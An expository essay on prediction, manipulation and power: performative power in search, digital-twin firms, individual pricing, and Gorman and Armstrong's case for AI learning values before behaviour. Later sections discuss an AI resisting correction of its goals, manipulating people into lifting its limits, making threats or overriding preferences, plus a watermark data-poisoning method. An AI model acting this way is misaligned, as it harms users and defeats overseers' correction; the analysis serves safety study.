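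A platform can predict a viewer more accurately by learning about their tastes or by steering what they watch. Suppose a viewer watches comedies half the time and documentaries the other half, so that even the best possible guess about the next video is right 50 per cent of the time. The platform then starts playing another comedy automatically after each video, and the viewer ends up watching comedies 90 per cent of the time. Guessing "comedy" is now right 90 per cent of the time, although the platform has learned nothing about the viewer's tastes.

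When a company reports that its predictions about users keep improving, it may be getting to know them better or narrowing what they do, and its own figures don't distinguish between the two. Experiments that test digital twins on survey answers avoid this problem because the twins have no influence on the people they copy.

Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can reduce a firm's error by at most 4LP, where P is the firm's performative power and L is how sharply its error responds to changes in people's data. A firm with no performative power can therefore reduce its error only by learning. They compare this firm to a small seller that has to accept the market price, and a firm with high performative power to a monopolist that can set its own.

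### Moving a search result

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search, meaning how many clicks a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results. They built a browser extension that hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it swapped some of the results at random. Over five months, 85 volunteers used search engines as they normally would and made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google.

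Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its traffic. Google's performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.19. Moving the result down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On pages where Google normally showed a shopping box, the box, advertisements and a one-place drop together cut clicks by 66 per cent. The researchers had approached the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone, but the European Commission reported a similar loss from a two-place drop in Britain.

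The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service over its rivals'. To estimate Google's power over a rival from clicks on a page, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume that 80 per cent of the rival's search traffic comes from Google, that the rival is among the top two results for 70 per cent of that traffic, and that the effect in second place is a fifth smaller than in first. Under these assumptions, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the rival's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

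The extension had no information about who was searching and treated everyone alike, which shows that control over the page was enough to move clicks. A search engine that also chose a different order for each person could move at least as many, though the experiment doesn't show how many more.

### One person in a million

Performative power is an average over users, so complete control of a single person barely raises it. A chatbot might have a million users, one of whom is a finance minister deciding whether to devalue the currency. If the company behind the chatbot could reverse the minister's decision and influence nobody else, its performative power would be 0.000001. If the company could get every user to switch from a blue background to a green one, its performative power over backgrounds would be 1.

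Investigators can partly solve this problem because the definition lets them choose the population and the distance measure. If they take the minister as the whole population, P is 1. They could also weight each changed decision by how many people it affects. Either way, they must know in advance whose decisions to examine. If they don't, they could report the largest effect on any one user alongside the average. However, measuring one person's response takes many observations, which aren't available for a one-time decision such as the minister's devaluation of a currency.

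Selective manipulation also has little effect on an average. Suppose a chatbot manipulates only the most susceptible 2 per cent of its users, as in the training experiments described earlier. If each user is counted as either changed or unchanged, the manipulation can raise the share who changed by at most 2 percentage points.

### Domination, hypernudges and prediction markets

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that power over people can wrong them even if nobody uses it. To *dominate* someone, in Pettit's sense, is to be able to interfere at will in their choices. The slave of a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because the master allows it. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so a company that could manipulate a user whenever it liked would dominate that user even if it never did. Performative power also depends on what a firm could do, but the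 formula leaves out whether anyone can hold the firm to account, which matters most to Pettit.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost none of it. The two views would differ considerably on a hospital that holds accurate models of its patients and has no reason to misuse them. They would differ less on a company that earns money by steering people, because interference is then likely. Pettit's view also has some practical support, since a model built with good intentions may later be misused if the company that built it changes owners or thieves copy its files.

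Karen Yeung (2017) described how such interference might work, using the term *hypernudge*. An ordinary nudge, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen, is the same for everybody. In a hypernudge, software keeps rearranging the options for each person as new data comes in. Yeung worries that people cannot see this happening or contest it. Cass Sunstein, one of the originators of nudging, has long defended nudges by arguing that somebody has to arrange the options. Search results do have to appear in some order, but that order doesn't have to be based on each reader's weaknesses.

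The experiments in earlier sections support only part of Yeung's account. In them, constant adjustment seems to have mattered more than the personal profile.

Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology companies collect more data than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions, mainly to advertisers, in what she calls behavioural futures markets. In her view, competition to sell more certain predictions leads the companies to shape behaviour, because they can predict an action most reliably by causing it. This difference between predicting behaviour and shaping it is close to the one between learning and steering, which Hardt and colleagues derived mathematically.

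Evgeny Morozov objects that the ordinary pursuit of profit explains most of what Zuboff describes. Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff believes the companies' sales talk about how well they can persuade people, when their power comes mainly from monopoly. The search experiment fits Doctorow's account better, since moving a website down one place cut its clicks by 44 per cent without using any knowledge of the person searching. Zuboff's account better explains individual pricing, which is discussed below.

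### What happens when people learn the prediction

The poker player lost an advantage once the opponent knew about it. Economists have long asked whether people can always defeat a prediction by learning of it. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasts were impossible, because a forecast that many people read will change what they do.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but some voters prefer to help whoever is behind. If a newspaper forecasts a share of ŷ, the candidate gets

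R(ŷ) = 0.7 − 0.4ŷ

A forecast of 60 per cent produces a result of 46 per cent, which makes the forecast wrong, while a forecast of 50 per cent produces exactly 50 per cent. A forecast that matches its own result exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing of a square and its diagonal from bottom left to top right. Any unbroken line drawn inside the square from the left side to the right must touch the diagonal.

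The proof does not help a forecaster who wants to announce a single person's yes-or-no choice. A contrarian shopper does the opposite of whatever is announced, so neither "you will buy" nor "you will leave" can be right. The forecast "you will buy with probability 0.5" would be correct if the shopper responded by tossing a coin, but it would be useless to a shop.

Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that someone determined to defy a prediction doesn't need to hear it. Anyone with the same information and reasoning ability as the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this assumes the predictor and the contrarian both have time to finish their reasoning. If each has to work through the other's reasoning, each may need the other to finish first. In practice the predictor has a large advantage, because a company can run its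 model of a shopper in a fraction of a second and the shopper has no copy of it.

Secrecy therefore protects the power that comes from knowledge. But a general warning, like the pop-ups that Carrella and colleagues tested, does little to reduce that power. The pop-ups did not tell people which of their reactions the advertiser was counting on, and people who like an advertisement may not want to resist it.

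On digital platforms, a private prediction can now affect what it predicts, which Grunberg and Modigliani assumed it could not. A video service that predicts someone will like a video puts it at the top of the page, which makes them more likely to watch it. The viewer never sees the prediction, so they have no chance to defy it.

Disclosure does less against power that comes from control. A website that knows Google has moved it down the page still loses the clicks.

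### Digital twins for sale

Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, three of the researchers behind the interview study described earlier, founded the company Simile with Lainie Yallen. In July 2026 the company announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), Simile started from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people and has since added data from a few million more, with help from the polling company Gallup and other partners. Clients choose a population, question its AI twins, and pay partly by the number of twins. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile promises a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale".

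One client, the American pharmacy company CVS Health, used digital twins of 400,000 people to learn how to get patients to take their medicine. CVS would know more than its patients do about how they react, and it decides which reminders they get. CVS also makes money when patients fill prescriptions, but its aims largely match theirs. Because of this, and because most patients could use another pharmacy, the power asymmetry is fairly mild. Using the twins this way could also save lives.

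A client can also test things on a twin that it could not test on a person. Gizmodo reports that Simile's customers may ask their twins as many questions as they like. A real patient shown a hundred versions of a reminder would get tired or suspicious. The client can restart the twin after each test, and the testing doesn't alert the person it copies. Dezfouli's team relied on the same advantage when they trained their agent against a model of human players.

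A client may use a twin to influence people other than the person interviewed to create it. A panel member can agree to have a twin, but a patient who gets a reminder tested on that twin may never have heard of Simile. Any power the twin gives a client over the panel member depends on whether the client knows who they are and can reach them.

Simile reports accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent, depending on the question and the population. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, notes that these figures are the company's own and that the premise is contested. Independent tests have found that twins predict individuals much less accurately. Turing Post considers the evidence strongest for a narrower use, in which simulated populations help a company decide which ideas to test in a real experiment.

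Aaru, a competitor, puts less weight on interviews. Roytburg (2026) reports that Aaru simulated the voters in a New York mayoral election with agents built from card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, and came within 2,000 votes of the result. Errors about individual voters can cancel out in a total, so the close result is weak evidence that Aaru could predict how any one of them voted. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese survey of the industry, points out that Aaru got the 2024 American presidential election wrong and that the field has no common standard for checking such forecasts.

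Aaru's partnership with Interpublic, an advertising group, shows how predictions about people can be combined with a means of influencing them. *IPG Predictive Partnership and 'Simulation Studio'* (Daily Research News, 2025) describes a plan to combine Aaru's simulations with the work of Acxiom, Interpublic's data and targeting arm, which specialises in linking records to identities and managing audiences for advertisements. Interpublic could use a simulation to estimate which message will work on a certain kind of person, then use Acxiom to help find people of that kind.

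Sellers of digital twins say that they spare people from being test subjects. Simile compares itself to a flight simulator, which lets pilots train without real passengers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that software developers can try a new design on simulated users before real ones see it. *The Human Layer of AI*, by Simile investor Bain Capital Ventures, adds that simulation gives decision-makers a more honest view of the people their decisions affect. These benefits are plausible, particularly where the alternative is to test nothing. But a client can choose whether to use the same simulated users to find the cancellation page that people understand best or the one they are most likely to give up on.

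### Three prices for one coat

Individual pricing lets a seller profit directly from a model of a person. Suppose a coat costs a shop $50, and three shoppers would pay up to $120, $90 and $70 for it. If the shop charges everyone the same price, it does best at $90, selling two coats for a total profit of $80. The first shopper pays $30 less than the coat is worth to them, and the third doesn't buy one.

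If the shop knows each shopper's limit, it can charge $120, $90 and $70. All three get a coat, and the shop makes a profit of $130. The third shopper can now buy one, which is the usual argument for individual pricing. But each shopper pays the most they were willing to pay, so the shop takes the entire benefit of all three sales.

Real models are less precise, and the results are more mixed. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested individual prices for business customers of the recruitment website ZipRecruiter (*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, 2023). Individual prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent over the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers were better off, but customers lost overall, because those who paid more lost more in total than the others gained.

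The US Federal Trade Commission reported in January 2025 that companies which help retailers set prices can draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and even mouse movements. A shop can profit from such data without persuading anybody, as long as it can estimate fairly well the most a person will pay. The person usually doesn't know the lowest price the shop would accept.

### Could competition or a personal AI agent restore the balance?

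A shop can't charge anyone $120 for a coat that another shop sells for $60, however well it knows them. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simplified market where two firms offer perfect substitutes, competition reduces the performative power of both to zero.

In their model, though, people always know which firm offers the better deal and can switch to it freely. People who don't notice manipulation, as Li and Yin's participants apparently did not, have no reason to switch. A social network that has all of somebody's friends on it also has no perfect substitute. Hardt and colleagues add that if competing firms collude, together they regain the power of a monopoly.

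Users can also act together. In a result that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a group of users adds a harmless mark to its data, such as an invisible watermark in videos, to teach a platform's model to associate the mark with something the group wants, such as promotion. If the group makes up a fraction α of the data and the mark occurs naturally in a fraction ξ, the model responds to the mark as intended with a probability of at least

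1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

For a group of 1 per cent and a mark that occurs in one item in a thousand, this is about 0.90. A small group can therefore have a lot of influence if it is organised and the platform doesn't filter out the marked data. This would help people who supply a platform with videos or music more than it would help someone buying a coat.

A shopper might do better with their own AI agent. It could compare prices, remove notices from the page, and hide the shopper's history from the shop. It could also build a model of the shop, for instance by recording how often "last one left" turned out to be true. These measures would address both the one-sided knowledge and the shop's control over what the shopper sees. But the agent could not provide another seller where there is only one, and shops might learn to predict a popular agent more easily than its many different users.

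The agent's provider would also be in a stronger position than any shop. It would hold the most detailed model of the shopper and decide which offers they saw, and after years of use the shopper might find it hard to leave. If the provider earned a commission on sales, its aims would conflict with the shopper's too.

Even a loyal agent would have to decide whether to show a shopper a notice that was true. A shopper who wants the coat would be glad to see it, but one who only fears missing out would be better off without it. Both have bought in the same circumstances in the past, so an agent that knew only their behaviour could not tell which one it was working for.

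## The argument that AI should learn values before behaviour

A shopping agent that knew what its owner valued, and not only how they behaved, could decide whether to show the notice. Gorman and Armstrong argue that an AI should learn people's values first, and should learn as little as possible about how people behave and where they are irrational. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that knows a person's policy, π, can predict how the person will react to anything it does, and this gives it power over them.
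2. π does not determine the person's preferences, R, so an AI can know what people will do without knowing what they want.
3. R and the planner, p, each reveal much of π. An AI that learns what people want therefore also learns a good deal about how they will act.
4. An AI is *aligned* if it aims to give people what they value, and to do that it must know R. Until it has learned R it is not aligned, but it is already gaining power.

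The danger is that an AI becomes powerful before it has the right aims. The steering experiments described earlier support the first step, as long as the AI knows the effects of its actions and can take those actions. The second and third steps are claims about information.

### Opposite values, same behaviour

Gorman and Armstrong write the second step as

H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Anyone who knows both R and p can work out π, but π is not enough to work out R and p when different pairs produce the same behaviour, as they do for the two shoppers.

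Armstrong gives an example in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*. Someone bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules make it sensible to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each bid, the auctioneer mentions an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0. The bids are:

| Chocolate | After hearing 60 | After hearing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk, described as "sweet" | €50 | €30 |
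| Dark, described as "sour" | €40 | €20 |

Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that would all lead to these four bids. The obvious explanation is that the bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that anchoring bias pulls each bid €10 towards the number. Alternatively, the bidder might prefer dark chocolate by the same margin, and add €10 for the pleasant word "sweet" and subtract €10 for the unpleasant word "sour". Or they might have no anchoring bias and simply enjoy naming a number close to the last one they heard. If the six are equally likely, somebody who knows the bids still needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information to tell which is right.

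The inequality alone does not establish the second step, since the missing information could be entirely about p. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does establish it, by showing that for any policy π and any preferences, some planner turns those preferences into π. One such planner ignores the preferences and always produces π. Any set of values is therefore compatible with anything a person does.

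An AI that infers someone's values from their behaviour could even get them exactly backwards. A perfectly rational agent with preferences R behaves exactly like a perfectly anti-rational agent with preferences −R. The second agent always picks the worst option by its own standards, and the worst option according to −R is the best according to R. A man who has soup for lunch every day may love soup and choose well, or hate soup and choose as badly as he can. If an AI concluded that he hates soup, it would try to help him by stopping him from having it.

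Nobody is anti-rational in this way, but opposite values can also lead to the same action for believable reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. If she wants the money, she called because the odds favour her. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she called because his confidence suggests he has the winning pair. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which motive she had, but only if they knew what each part of that reasoning stood for.

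Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve such ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The reversed explanation is longer than the original by little more than two minus signs. Two other short explanations fit any behaviour. In one, the person values nothing and follows π mechanically. In the other, the person values only doing what π prescribes, so everything they do is a success. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

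That last claim is a conjecture. If a person's actual values and biases were the shortest way to generate their behaviour, as they could be, a preference for simplicity would favour them over the two mechanical explanations, but would still barely distinguish them from their reverse. One of the paper's reviewers for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) considered the result about simplicity its main contribution, because a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved something very close to the rest.

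To get from behaviour to values, an AI therefore needs what Armstrong and his co-authors call *normative assumptions*, about what people value or how rational they are, that nobody can derive from observation alone. One example is the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Gorman and Armstrong think people share too many of these assumptions for anyone to write them all down. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests a shortcut, which is to tell an AI that already understands human concepts to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

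### Learning by experiment

An AI could also try to separate values from biases by changing a person's situation and watching how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for some biases but not others. In the paper's model, a user repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed, and the AI sees the choices but not the results.

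Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants that serve good meals 80 and 40 per cent of the time, but fails to register half of the good meals. If both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, this diner behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose restaurants are good 40 and 20 per cent of the time, and no amount of watching which restaurants they pick can distinguish them.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. A diner who is convinced a restaurant is good will tend to discount a bad meal there. An AI could detect this by arranging a run of bad meals at that restaurant. An unbiased diner would give up on it, while the biased one would keep going back. Biechy and colleagues show that a long enough run can distinguish the two with an arbitrarily small chance of error, provided the bias is strong enough at the start. The same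 test fails for the diner who misses half the good meals, because that diner registers every bad one correctly.

This makes it harder to learn values before gaining power. An AI that can spoil someone's dinner several times in a row already has power over them. In the main version of the method, the AI also forces the diner to keep returning during the run. A gentler version doesn't interfere with the diner's choices, but the AI still controls the results.

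### How much values reveal about behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also complicates the third step of the argument. If any preferences are compatible with any policy, then an AI that learned R but knew nothing about p would have learned nothing about π. Knowing that a shopper wants a coat helps to predict a purchase only if we assume that people tend to pursue what they want.

The assumption that values are a good guide to behaviour is reasonable, but it also implies that behaviour contains a good deal of information about values. In information theory, the average number of bits that R reveals about π always equals the average number that π reveals about R.

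The information that policy and preferences share can still make up very different fractions of each. Suppose it takes 3 bits to specify a person's policy π and 10 to specify their preferences R, and the two have 3 bits in common. Then an AI that knows R knows all of π, while an AI that knows π has only three tenths of the information in R. Gorman and Armstrong think the worst case would be one where policy is easy to infer from preferences, preferences are hard to infer from policy, and irrationalities are easy to exploit. Their paper does not measure whether people are like this.

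### The unfinished AI and the constrained AI

Gorman and Armstrong apply the argument to two kinds of AI. The first is an AI whose developers are still trying to align it. Because they can't write down all the normative assumptions in advance, they try some out, let the AI learn from human behaviour, see what it does, and revise the assumptions. Until they finish, the AI has the wrong goals, and if it becomes powerful before then, it may resist changes to them. Earlier work by Armstrong and others showed that an algorithm that learns its goals while pursuing them can have an incentive to manipulate what it learns.

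The second is an unaligned AI with limited power, such as a recommender system that can only suggest videos, or a program that its developers have cut off from the internet. The better it can predict people, the more easily it can manipulate them into removing its limits.

In both cases, the safest AI is one that knows as much as possible about R and as little as possible about π and p. For the constrained AI, Gorman and Armstrong rank knowing R as safest, knowing π as less safe, and knowing only p as least safe. They argue that, to get its way, an AI that knows only what people want has to offer them something they want, while one that knows only their irrationalities has nothing to offer and must exploit them.

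The two shoppers illustrate the ranking. A shop that knows only that the first shopper is waiting for a discount can sell to them by lowering the price. If it knows only that the second shopper panics at a "last one left" notice, it can profit only by causing panic. A shop that knows only the shoppers' policies will use the notice on both.

The ranking is also an argument against a popular plan for learning values, which is to study people's biases first and then correct for them when inferring values from behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong accept that biases (p) and behaviour (π) together would reveal values (R), except for preferences that could never affect any action. But an AI following this plan would learn about biases, the most dangerous knowledge, before it learned about values, the safest.

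### The video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the ranking with a simulated recommender system that each day chooses one of 1,000 new videos for a user. The system gets one point if the user watches the whole video and no points otherwise.

Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe how far a video has qualities that people might value, such as its genre and characters. Another five describe its tricks, such as cliff-hangers and lists. Each user has five matching numbers for tastes and five for susceptibility to the tricks. Δ_R is the distance between the video's qualities and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

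exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

and the value of watching to the user is

10 − 100Δ_R²

Doing something else has a value of zero, so a video is worth watching only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. The tricks affect whether people watch but not how much they benefit.

Compare two videos:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the user's tastes, Δ_R² | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Distance from the user's weaknesses, Δ_p² | 0.6 | 0.1 |
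| Probability of watching | 52% | 78% |
| Value to the user if watched | +5 | −5 |

A system designed to keep users watching will choose video B, which leaves them worse off. One designed to please users will choose video A, although they will turn it off nearly half the time.

The simulation compared five systems and averaged the results over 150 users. Four were designed to get the user to watch. One was given both the user's tastes and weaknesses, one only the tastes, one only the weaknesses, and one neither. The last three inferred what they weren't given by generating 1,000 imaginary users and giving more weight to those whose tastes and weaknesses best explained what the real user had watched so far. The fifth, aligned system was given the tastes and always chose the closest match to them.

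The system with full knowledge got people to watch 77 per cent of its videos but gave them an average reward of about −2.4 per recommendation. The aligned system got them to watch about 46 per cent, and their average reward was about +3. The system that knew neither tastes nor weaknesses began with a success rate below 40 per cent and slowly improved.

The system given only users' tastes and the system given only their weaknesses were equally successful at getting people to watch, but users did better with the first. The first system began with videos users liked fairly well, but its choices became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. The second began by exploiting those weaknesses as much as it could, and its choices improved as it learned users' tastes.

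### What the simulation assumes

The simulation was bound to rank knowledge of weaknesses (p) as worse for users than knowledge of tastes (R), because its formula for reward counts only tastes. Its formula for watching treats tastes and weaknesses identically, so the two partly informed systems were equally successful. The simulation shows how the argument works but provides no independent evidence for it.

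Whether the −2.4 is negative depends on how rewarding users' alternatives are assumed to be. A success rate of 77 per cent corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. Because nothing makes the system favour tastes over weaknesses, this splits about equally, 0.13 for each. Watching is then worth roughly 10 − 13.1 = −3.1, or −2.4 per recommendation once unwatched videos are counted. If users had less rewarding alternatives, and the 10 in the formula were 15, the same system would give them about +1.5. The aligned system would still do better, at about +5.3.

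Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that they treat exploited irrationalities as neutral in value, when exploitation can be harmful in itself. They cite a 2018 field experiment in which people sometimes clicked more because they were having trouble finding what they wanted. If exploitation does harm people, the model understates the danger. But it can also overstate the danger, because it counts cliff-hangers as tricks and plenty of viewers enjoy them. Deciding whether a viewer's response to a cliff-hanger belongs in R or in p requires a normative assumption, because observed behaviour alone cannot settle it.

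Users can be harmed even when they act rationally. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) divides a user into two decision-makers, called system 1 and system 2, and measures the user's benefit by system 2's standards. It finds that time spent on a platform can be a poor guide to that benefit even when system 1 plays no part. For example, someone who finds a good recipe in two minutes may be happier than someone who needs twenty.

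The most important result for the argument about order is that all four systems that tried to maximise watching ended up treating users much as the one with full knowledge did. Learning R first gave users a better start but no lasting protection, because the system's goal never changed and it kept observing what they did. The argument is therefore stronger for an AI in development than for the recommender, because developers can use the early period to correct the AI's goals, whereas nobody in the simulation corrects the recommender's.

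### Grounded knowledge

An AI has *grounded knowledge* when it can connect its data to the things in the world that the data describe. Gorman and Armstrong imagine someone asking a search engine whether to worry that their nose is still dripping after a fight. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu cases from searches, might have counted this as a sign of flu, because it matched words without understanding them.

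The recommender in the simulation wastes information in the same way. It receives a timeline of each video's features and the time when the user stopped watching, but it uses only the average of each feature and whether the user reached the end. A person with the same records might notice that the user always leaves during the violent scenes.

Gorman and Armstrong modelled a system that interpreted its records by having it learn one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time the user rejected a video. It started no better than the system given no information about the user, soon overtook the two given only the user's tastes or only their weaknesses, and approached the one given full information.

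The worry is that a system's power over a user could jump suddenly. Suppose a system has stored ten rejections without understanding them, and then an upgrade lets it interpret them all. If each rejection reveals one of the user's ten numbers at random, the system would immediately learn an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, of them. Its power would rise without any new data, so limits on further data collection would come too late. Gorman and Armstrong call this stored potential an "overhang".

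Companies have years of logs, and language models can now read the messages and screenshots in them, so the possibility is more realistic than it was in 2022. But the simulated system was given the correct numbers, and real records are less revealing, even to a program that understands them. The two-hour interviews described earlier, for example, revealed almost nothing about who would be generous with money. A jump in a real system would probably be smaller than the simulated one, at least for behaviour the records do not cover.

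### Threats

An AI that knows only R does not always need to offer people a good deal. Suppose it knows that somebody values their family photographs more than anything else they own. It could offer to restore damaged photographs for a fee, or it could threaten to delete them unless the person paid. Both approaches use knowledge of R, and neither relies on irrationality, so a perfectly rational person might well pay.

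The recommender cannot make threats because it can only suggest videos. This limit on its actions protects its users, not its ignorance of their weaknesses. An AI that also controlled people's files or money would be dangerous even if it knew only R. Even an honest offer can be a poor one, as the individual pricing example showed.

People who are unsure of their own values may be easier to threaten. A commenter on Armstrong's post *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* points out that this uncertainty increases a person's "attack surface". Someone who is unsure whether a harm matters may give in to a threat they could ignore if they were certain the harm did not matter.

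### Whether a helper needs to know p

A helper sometimes needs to know a person's weaknesses to protect that person. An agent that knew only the second shopper's preferences would know that buying the coat was a mistake, but not that a notice would lead the shopper to buy it. It could advise against the purchase but would have no reason to hide the notice.

The recommender model gives a similar result. Add a third video, C, with Δ_R² = 0.06 and Δ_p² = 0.2. It is worth +4 to the user, slightly less than video A, but the probability of watching it is 77 per cent instead of 52. Recommending C therefore gives the user 3.1 on average, compared with 2.6 for A. The aligned system recommends A because it uses only information about tastes. A system that also had information about the user's weaknesses could recommend C and do more good. This would still be manipulation as defined here, because it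 uses people's weaknesses to get them to watch the video, even if they enjoy it and most would be grateful.

Memory is a less awkward case. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated users who had to remember an object they had seen and then walk to the matching exit of a maze. The users chose sensibly given what they remembered, but some forgot faster than others. The researchers' method could estimate how quickly a user forgot from fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could then give a mildly forgetful user a hint and tell a very forgetful one where to go. The method needed only behaviour to estimate the rate of forgetting because the researchers had already supplied the extra assumptions that the theorem requires, in the form of a model of the maze and of how memory fails.

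Developers may also need some knowledge of p to learn R. They often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that these judgements contain biases and proposes training methods that identify and reduce them. A developer who knew nothing about human biases would train the model to satisfy those biases along with people's real preferences.

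The opposite danger is that a helper with good aims takes over. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI *overrides* a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Examples range from the mild, such as a manipulative advertisement, to the drastic, such as forced brain surgery. But the definition has no natural starting point for comparison, so failing to make someone more rational also counts as overriding them. An AI that cared only about satisfying R would therefore have a reason to improve people against their will. They write that it "would take control away from an irrational human", and accept that their mathematics does not yet include a person's right to decide for themselves. Perfect knowledge of R would make this worse, since the AI would have fewer doubts about its plans.

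*Policy Alignment*, a 2018 essay, proposes to avoid the problem by not separating a person's values from their beliefs. Even a perfectly rational person's choices don't reveal their values, because different combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. Someone who ignores flood warnings may think a flood very unlikely or may not much mind being flooded. The essay concludes that a helper should do what the person would want it to do, judged by the person's own beliefs as well as their values. Such a helper would not carry out a plan that the person was convinced would be a disaster, even if the helper itself was convinced the plan would turn out well. A helper that had learned only the person's values would go ahead.

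One reader objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket whether or not its owner approved. Another difficulty, which concerns power, is that the helper has to predict people's approval to know what they would want it to do. Approving is something people do, so the helper would need to learn part of π, though it would also have less licence to act against people's wishes.

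### Can anyone choose the order?

Gorman and Armstrong's advice assumes that developers can decide what an AI learns first. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, in which people describe what they want, what they did and the mistakes they made, often in the same paragraph. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, another commenter argued that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of knowledge about human values, and that a developer would have to try very hard to keep that knowledge out. The same must be true of human weaknesses, since a developer could not remove every description of panic buying without also removing much of what people have written about shopping.

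Developers have more choice over how a model learns about individuals. A newly trained model has a lot of information about people in general, but none about a private person who never appears in its training data. An assistant could ask this person about their goals before it started recording their clicks. It could also delete the record of clicks and keep the goals.

But an answer is also behaviour, so asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem of inferring values. The policy π covers what a person will say when asked, and people may answer out of politeness, pride or habit. Gorman and Armstrong themselves say that people often don't state what they really want. To treat an answer as evidence of R, an AI needs another normative assumption, such as that people who have had time to think mostly report their values correctly. Developers can choose only which behaviour to collect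 first and how to interpret it. Considered answers are probably a better place to start than clicks, since they reveal less about what a person does when tired or alarmed.

When a system learns only from clicks and viewing, users have to communicate their values by changing what they do. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of somebody who wants calm music while working but tends to let other music play once it starts. To steer the service towards calm music, the listener has to choose the other kind less often. This takes the most effort for people whose habits differ most from their intentions.

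### Learning each person's preferences

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes another argument for learning what people value, on different grounds. Gârbacea objects to the usual practice of combining many people's judgements into a single score and training a model to maximise it. If 60 per cent of people prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats, a model trained this way will give direct answers to everyone. Someone in the minority on several such questions will get a model that suits them badly on all of them. The people who supply the judgements also tend to be English-speaking, Western and educated. The paper reports that personalised models outperform others by 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a test of personalised writing and prediction.

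The paper acknowledges that a model that understands a person's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could work out which arguments and appeals would most likely overcome their resistance. It could also gradually change their preferences to suit its operator, which Gârbacea calls "preference laundering". The person would then sincerely ask for what the operator wanted to sell. A model that satisfied people's current preferences too well could also keep them from developing new ones.

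Gradual change of this kind is also a problem for Gorman and Armstrong, because they treat R as fixed. An AI that could alter R would not need to exploit people's irrationalities, because it could choose what they valued and then give them exactly that.

Some people would therefore avoid personalisation. Gârbacea replies that a single model for everyone is also a form of manipulation, because it pushes people towards the majority's norms. This stretches the meaning of "manipulation", because a model that gives everybody the same blunt answers may serve some of them badly, but it doesn't hide what it is doing or exploit a weakness. A better reply would be that personal information added little in the persuasion experiments, although none of them tested a model of someone's preferences built up over years.

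The two papers also mean different things by learning preferences. Gorman and Armstrong want an AI to learn a person's values (R) and as little else as possible. Gârbacea would have models learn from ratings, corrections and stated preferences, as well as from engagement and how people edit the model's answers. By the first paper's standards, much of this treats behaviour (π) as if it were R. An assistant trained on such signals would learn that a user always gives in after the third reminder, and might record this as a preference for reminders.

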